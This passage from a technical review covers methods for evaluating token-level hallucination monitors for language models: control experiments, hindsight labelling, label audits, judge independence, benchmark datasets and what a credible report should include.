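*Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran this kind of control on agents whose tools sometimes fail without an error message. When a detector noticed a bad result, the system added a general warning. In the control, it held the warning back and attached it to the next result that looked fine. Each version ran on 57 tasks with two models:

| Version | Tasks completed, Flash model | Tasks completed, Pro model |
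|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 12 | 14 |
| Warning on the bad result | 16 | 17 |
| Same warning on a later, good result | 17 | 15 |

The detector's warnings produced gains over no warnings, but misplaced warnings did about as well. Warning on every result gave larger gains than either, 14 and 21 points over no warnings. The experiment gives no evidence that correct timing helped, though it had too few tasks to rule out a small benefit.

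*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses two controls to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the intervention. The first keeps the number of interventions but shuffles which prompts receive them, and the second keeps the real flags but replaces the intervention with a random one. The paper's main comparison includes only one run of each. Testers should repeat random controls several times, since one lucky draw could hide a real effect.

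For a hallucination monitor, the random flags should also match the monitor's flags in position and length. If the monitor mostly flags names near the end of answers, random flags on all kinds of words would be too weak a control.

#### The same search without the monitor

A system that draws many candidates may improve simply because it has more to choose from. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 answers to each GSM8K problem from a model with about 1 billion parameters. A verifier then chose among them, with some of its verdicts deliberately reversed:

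| How the system chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |

Choosing among 32 answers with the verifier, even with 30% of its verdicts reversed, scored almost 8 points higher than taking a single answer, so the verdicts still carried some information. But a majority vote over the same 32 answers scored far higher without any verifier. The matching control for a monitor that triggers a search is to run the same search with the same number of candidates but without the monitor's scores.

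#### The reference model or detector alone

If a monitor consults a larger model, testers should also have that model answer the prompts by itself, a control missing from the Monitoring Decoding experiments. If the monitor uses a detector, they should try the same detector on finished answers, with the same computing budget for corrections. Otherwise, they can't tell whether checking *during* generation helped.

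A monitor's test scores can also be compared with how much answers improve when it is used. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used each verifier's measured performance to predict how much rejection sampling would help, then tested the predictions on 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers. The predictions tracked the actual gains, and tracked them more closely with ten attempts than with three. These verifiers judged finished solutions, but the same comparison makes sense for a monitor. If answers improve much more than one would predict from the monitor's recall and false positive rate, something other than its flags is probably responsible.

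### Labels made with hindsight

Most datasets, like RAGTruth, label errors in finished answers, which distorts the measured delay. Suppose the true year is 1932 and an annotator marks "opened in 1930" as wrong, where the tokens are "opened", "in", "19", "3" and "0". The error is certain only at "0", but a monitor that flags that token has a delay of four tokens, because the delay is counted from the start of the marked passage. Flagging "opened" would give a delay of zero, even though the statement was still true at that point.

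One solution is to mark both the start of the passage containing each error and the first token at which the error is certain. Tokens between these positions are undecided, so testers can leave them out of the false positive rate and report flags on them separately as early warnings.

Labels on prefixes can also be based on what comes later in the text. Lu, Pan and colleagues labelled every prefix of their reasoning texts, using the correctness of the final answer as a guide. They also filtered out texts with implausible changes of state, such as a sudden jump from bad reasoning to a correct conclusion. A live monitor has no access to the final answer and will also have to handle the kinds of texts they filtered out.

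Annotators who see only the prefix, as suggested for TokenHD, could mark it as already wrong, still open, or correct so far. This is slow, but labeling a few hundred prefixes cut at random points would show how far the ordinary labels can be trusted.

### Auditing the labels

To check their web-search labels, Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator independently research 50 labelled entities. The annotator agreed with 84% of the labels, though with only 50 items the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. They also checked the labelling with the planted-error test described earlier, where it had a recall of 80.6% and a false positive rate of 15.8%.

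Suppose those two rates hold for ordinary answers in which 10% of entities are wrong. Of 1,000 entities:

| | Labelled wrong | Labelled right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Actually right | 142 | 758 | 900 |
| Total | 223 | 777 | 1,000 |

Of the 223 entities labelled wrong, only 81 (36%) are really wrong. This is consistent with the 84% agreement with the human, because the labels in this table are right on 839 of the 1,000 entities.

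A perfect monitor would flag exactly the 100 real errors, but measured against these labels it would have a recall of 36% and a precision of 81%. If a monitor's mistakes were unrelated to the labeller's, a true recall of 70% and a true false positive rate of 10% would appear as 32% and 11.5%. A monitor that copied the labeller's mistakes would get a perfect score.

The published results don't fit these assumptions. Under them, a perfect monitor could reach a recall of only about 41%, even at a measured false positive rate of 10%, but the best probe reached 72% on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Many more than 10% of the entities may have been wrong, which is plausible because the prompts ask for obscure details. About a third would have to be wrong for a perfect monitor to reach 72%. The labeller may also mislabel correct entities as wrong less often on real answers than it did in the audit.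 Or the probe may have learned to predict the labeller's mistakes, since the same pipeline labelled its training and test data.

When Obeso and colleagues labelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, the AUC of two probes rose by only about 0.01. The labels therefore don't depend much on which of these models is used, but this doesn't establish that they are correct, because two models from one developer could make the same mistakes. A human check of a few hundred entities, drawn separately from those labelled wrong and those labelled right, would be more informative.

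#### Human labels and planted errors

Human labels also miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised set of RAGTruth labels that marks hallucinations in 676 answers originally labelled clean. If a monitor correctly flags one of these hallucinations, scoring against the original labels counts the flag as a false positive.

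*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) examined 2,524 human-marked passages that a detector based on GPT-5-mini had missed entirely. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to labelling errors. That share is only a rough guide, because no person checked the verdicts and both models come from OpenAI. Many of the detector's other apparent mistakes were disagreements about where an error begins and ends. When the detector marked too much text, the excess averaged 23 words.

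Planted errors have known positions, but they can be easier to find than natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose hallucinations a model wrote on request. The same approach reached only 66% to 69% on datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations. The audit above also used planted errors, so the labelling pipeline's recall on natural errors may be below 80.6%.

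### The judge must be independent of the monitor

The intervention test produces new text, so a person or program has to check it afresh. If the judge misses the same errors as the monitor, it will overstate the improvement. Suppose the original answers contain 100 errors, and neither the monitor nor the judge can detect 40 of them. The monitor removes 50 of the other 60. The judge counts a fall from 60 errors to 10, or 83%, but the true fall is from 100 to 50, or 50%. If the judge and the monitor also share false positives, the judge will count the removal of correct text as an improvement.

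*LettucePrevent*'s judge came from the same project as its detector. The connection is less obvious in TokenHD. Min and colleagues used GPT-5 and o3 to label its test solutions. About 90% of the weight in its training labels came from o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions. All five are OpenAI models, so TokenHD's score partly measures how well it reproduces the judgement of one developer's models. Human raters gave the labels a reassuring 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics. But GPT-5 and o3 scored only 86.7 and 82.0 in F1 against the labels they had jointly produced, so some of any detector's remaining error is disagreement over what to mark.

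A suitable judge uses evidence the monitor doesn't have, such as web search results, and comes from a different model family with different training data. Its input shouldn't show which answers the monitor changed. Models from different developers still make some of the same errors, so people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially on passages the monitor rewrote.

### Datasets for testing

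Several datasets now have labels finer than the whole answer:

| Dataset | What the labels mark | Who labelled it | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (2024) | Passages a document doesn't support | People | 17,790 answers from six models |
| *SHAM-Bench* (2026) | Wrong or unsupported passages | People | 6,461 examples from six older datasets |
| LongFact++ answers from Obeso and colleagues (2025) | Entities | Claude with web search | Long answers from five models |
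| PrefixNLI collection (2025) | Prefixes of summaries | Derived from RAGTruth's labels | About 213,000 prefixes |
| Reasoning texts from Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) | Sentences and prefixes | Claude 4.5 | Over 10,000 texts from three models |
| TRIVIA+ from Chen and colleagues (2026) | Sentences | People, up to six labels per sample | 3,224 samples from three models |

*CORTEX* (2026) calls RAGTruth the only public dataset that has both answers based on retrieved documents and human labels detailed enough for token-level tests. RAGTruth's answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. *LEMON* (2026) adds labelled answers from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models, which are newer but still well behind current ones.

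A monitor's score on RAGTruth alone is weak evidence of how well it will work on other text. Huang and Lane tested LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, on three question-answering datasets. Its F1 was 0.83 on RAGTruth, 0.46 on Mu-SHROOM and 0.24 on FAVABench. SHAM-Bench is a better test of transfer, but about 41% of it comes from RAGTruth, so its per-dataset scores are more useful than its overall score. The share of hallucinated words also varies, from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in an older set of summaries, so a threshold tuned on one dataset may fail on another.

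PsiloQA, the dataset introduced in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), covers several languages, but Huang and Lane report that 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations. They also report that a detector trained on it flags too much text when errors are rare.

The models in the table's datasets are mostly small or old, and current models make fewer and probably subtler errors. *HalluHard* tests newer models than the other work covered here, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but it checks references and claims only in finished replies. A builder who wants to monitor a current model will therefore need to label some of that model's answers.

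Estimating a monitor's recall of 70% to within 5 points requires about 320 real errors. If 2% of entities are wrong, that means labelling about 16,000 entities, or 400 answers with 40 entities each. Automatic labels alone aren't accurate enough at that error rate, because with the audit's figures only 9% of the entities labelled wrong would really be wrong. People would have to check every entity labelled wrong and a sample of the rest.

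### What a credible report should contain

- The generator, the prompts, the share of items that are wrong, and what counts as a hallucination.
- Scores from growing prefixes, with later text hidden and the threshold chosen on separate answers.
- Recall at a stated false positive rate, using the unit on which the system acts.
- The share of all errors caught within several delays, with misses included.
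- False flags per answer, and the share of clean answers with at least one.
- Answers repaired and answers spoiled, with confidence intervals, alongside refusals, fluency and time.
- Results for random flags at the same rate, for the same search without the monitor, and for the reference model or detector alone.
- Who or what made the labels, whether they saw later text, and how often a human check found them wrong.
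- A judge with no shared training data or model family, and a human check of its verdicts.
- Results on at least one subject and one generator that played no part in training.
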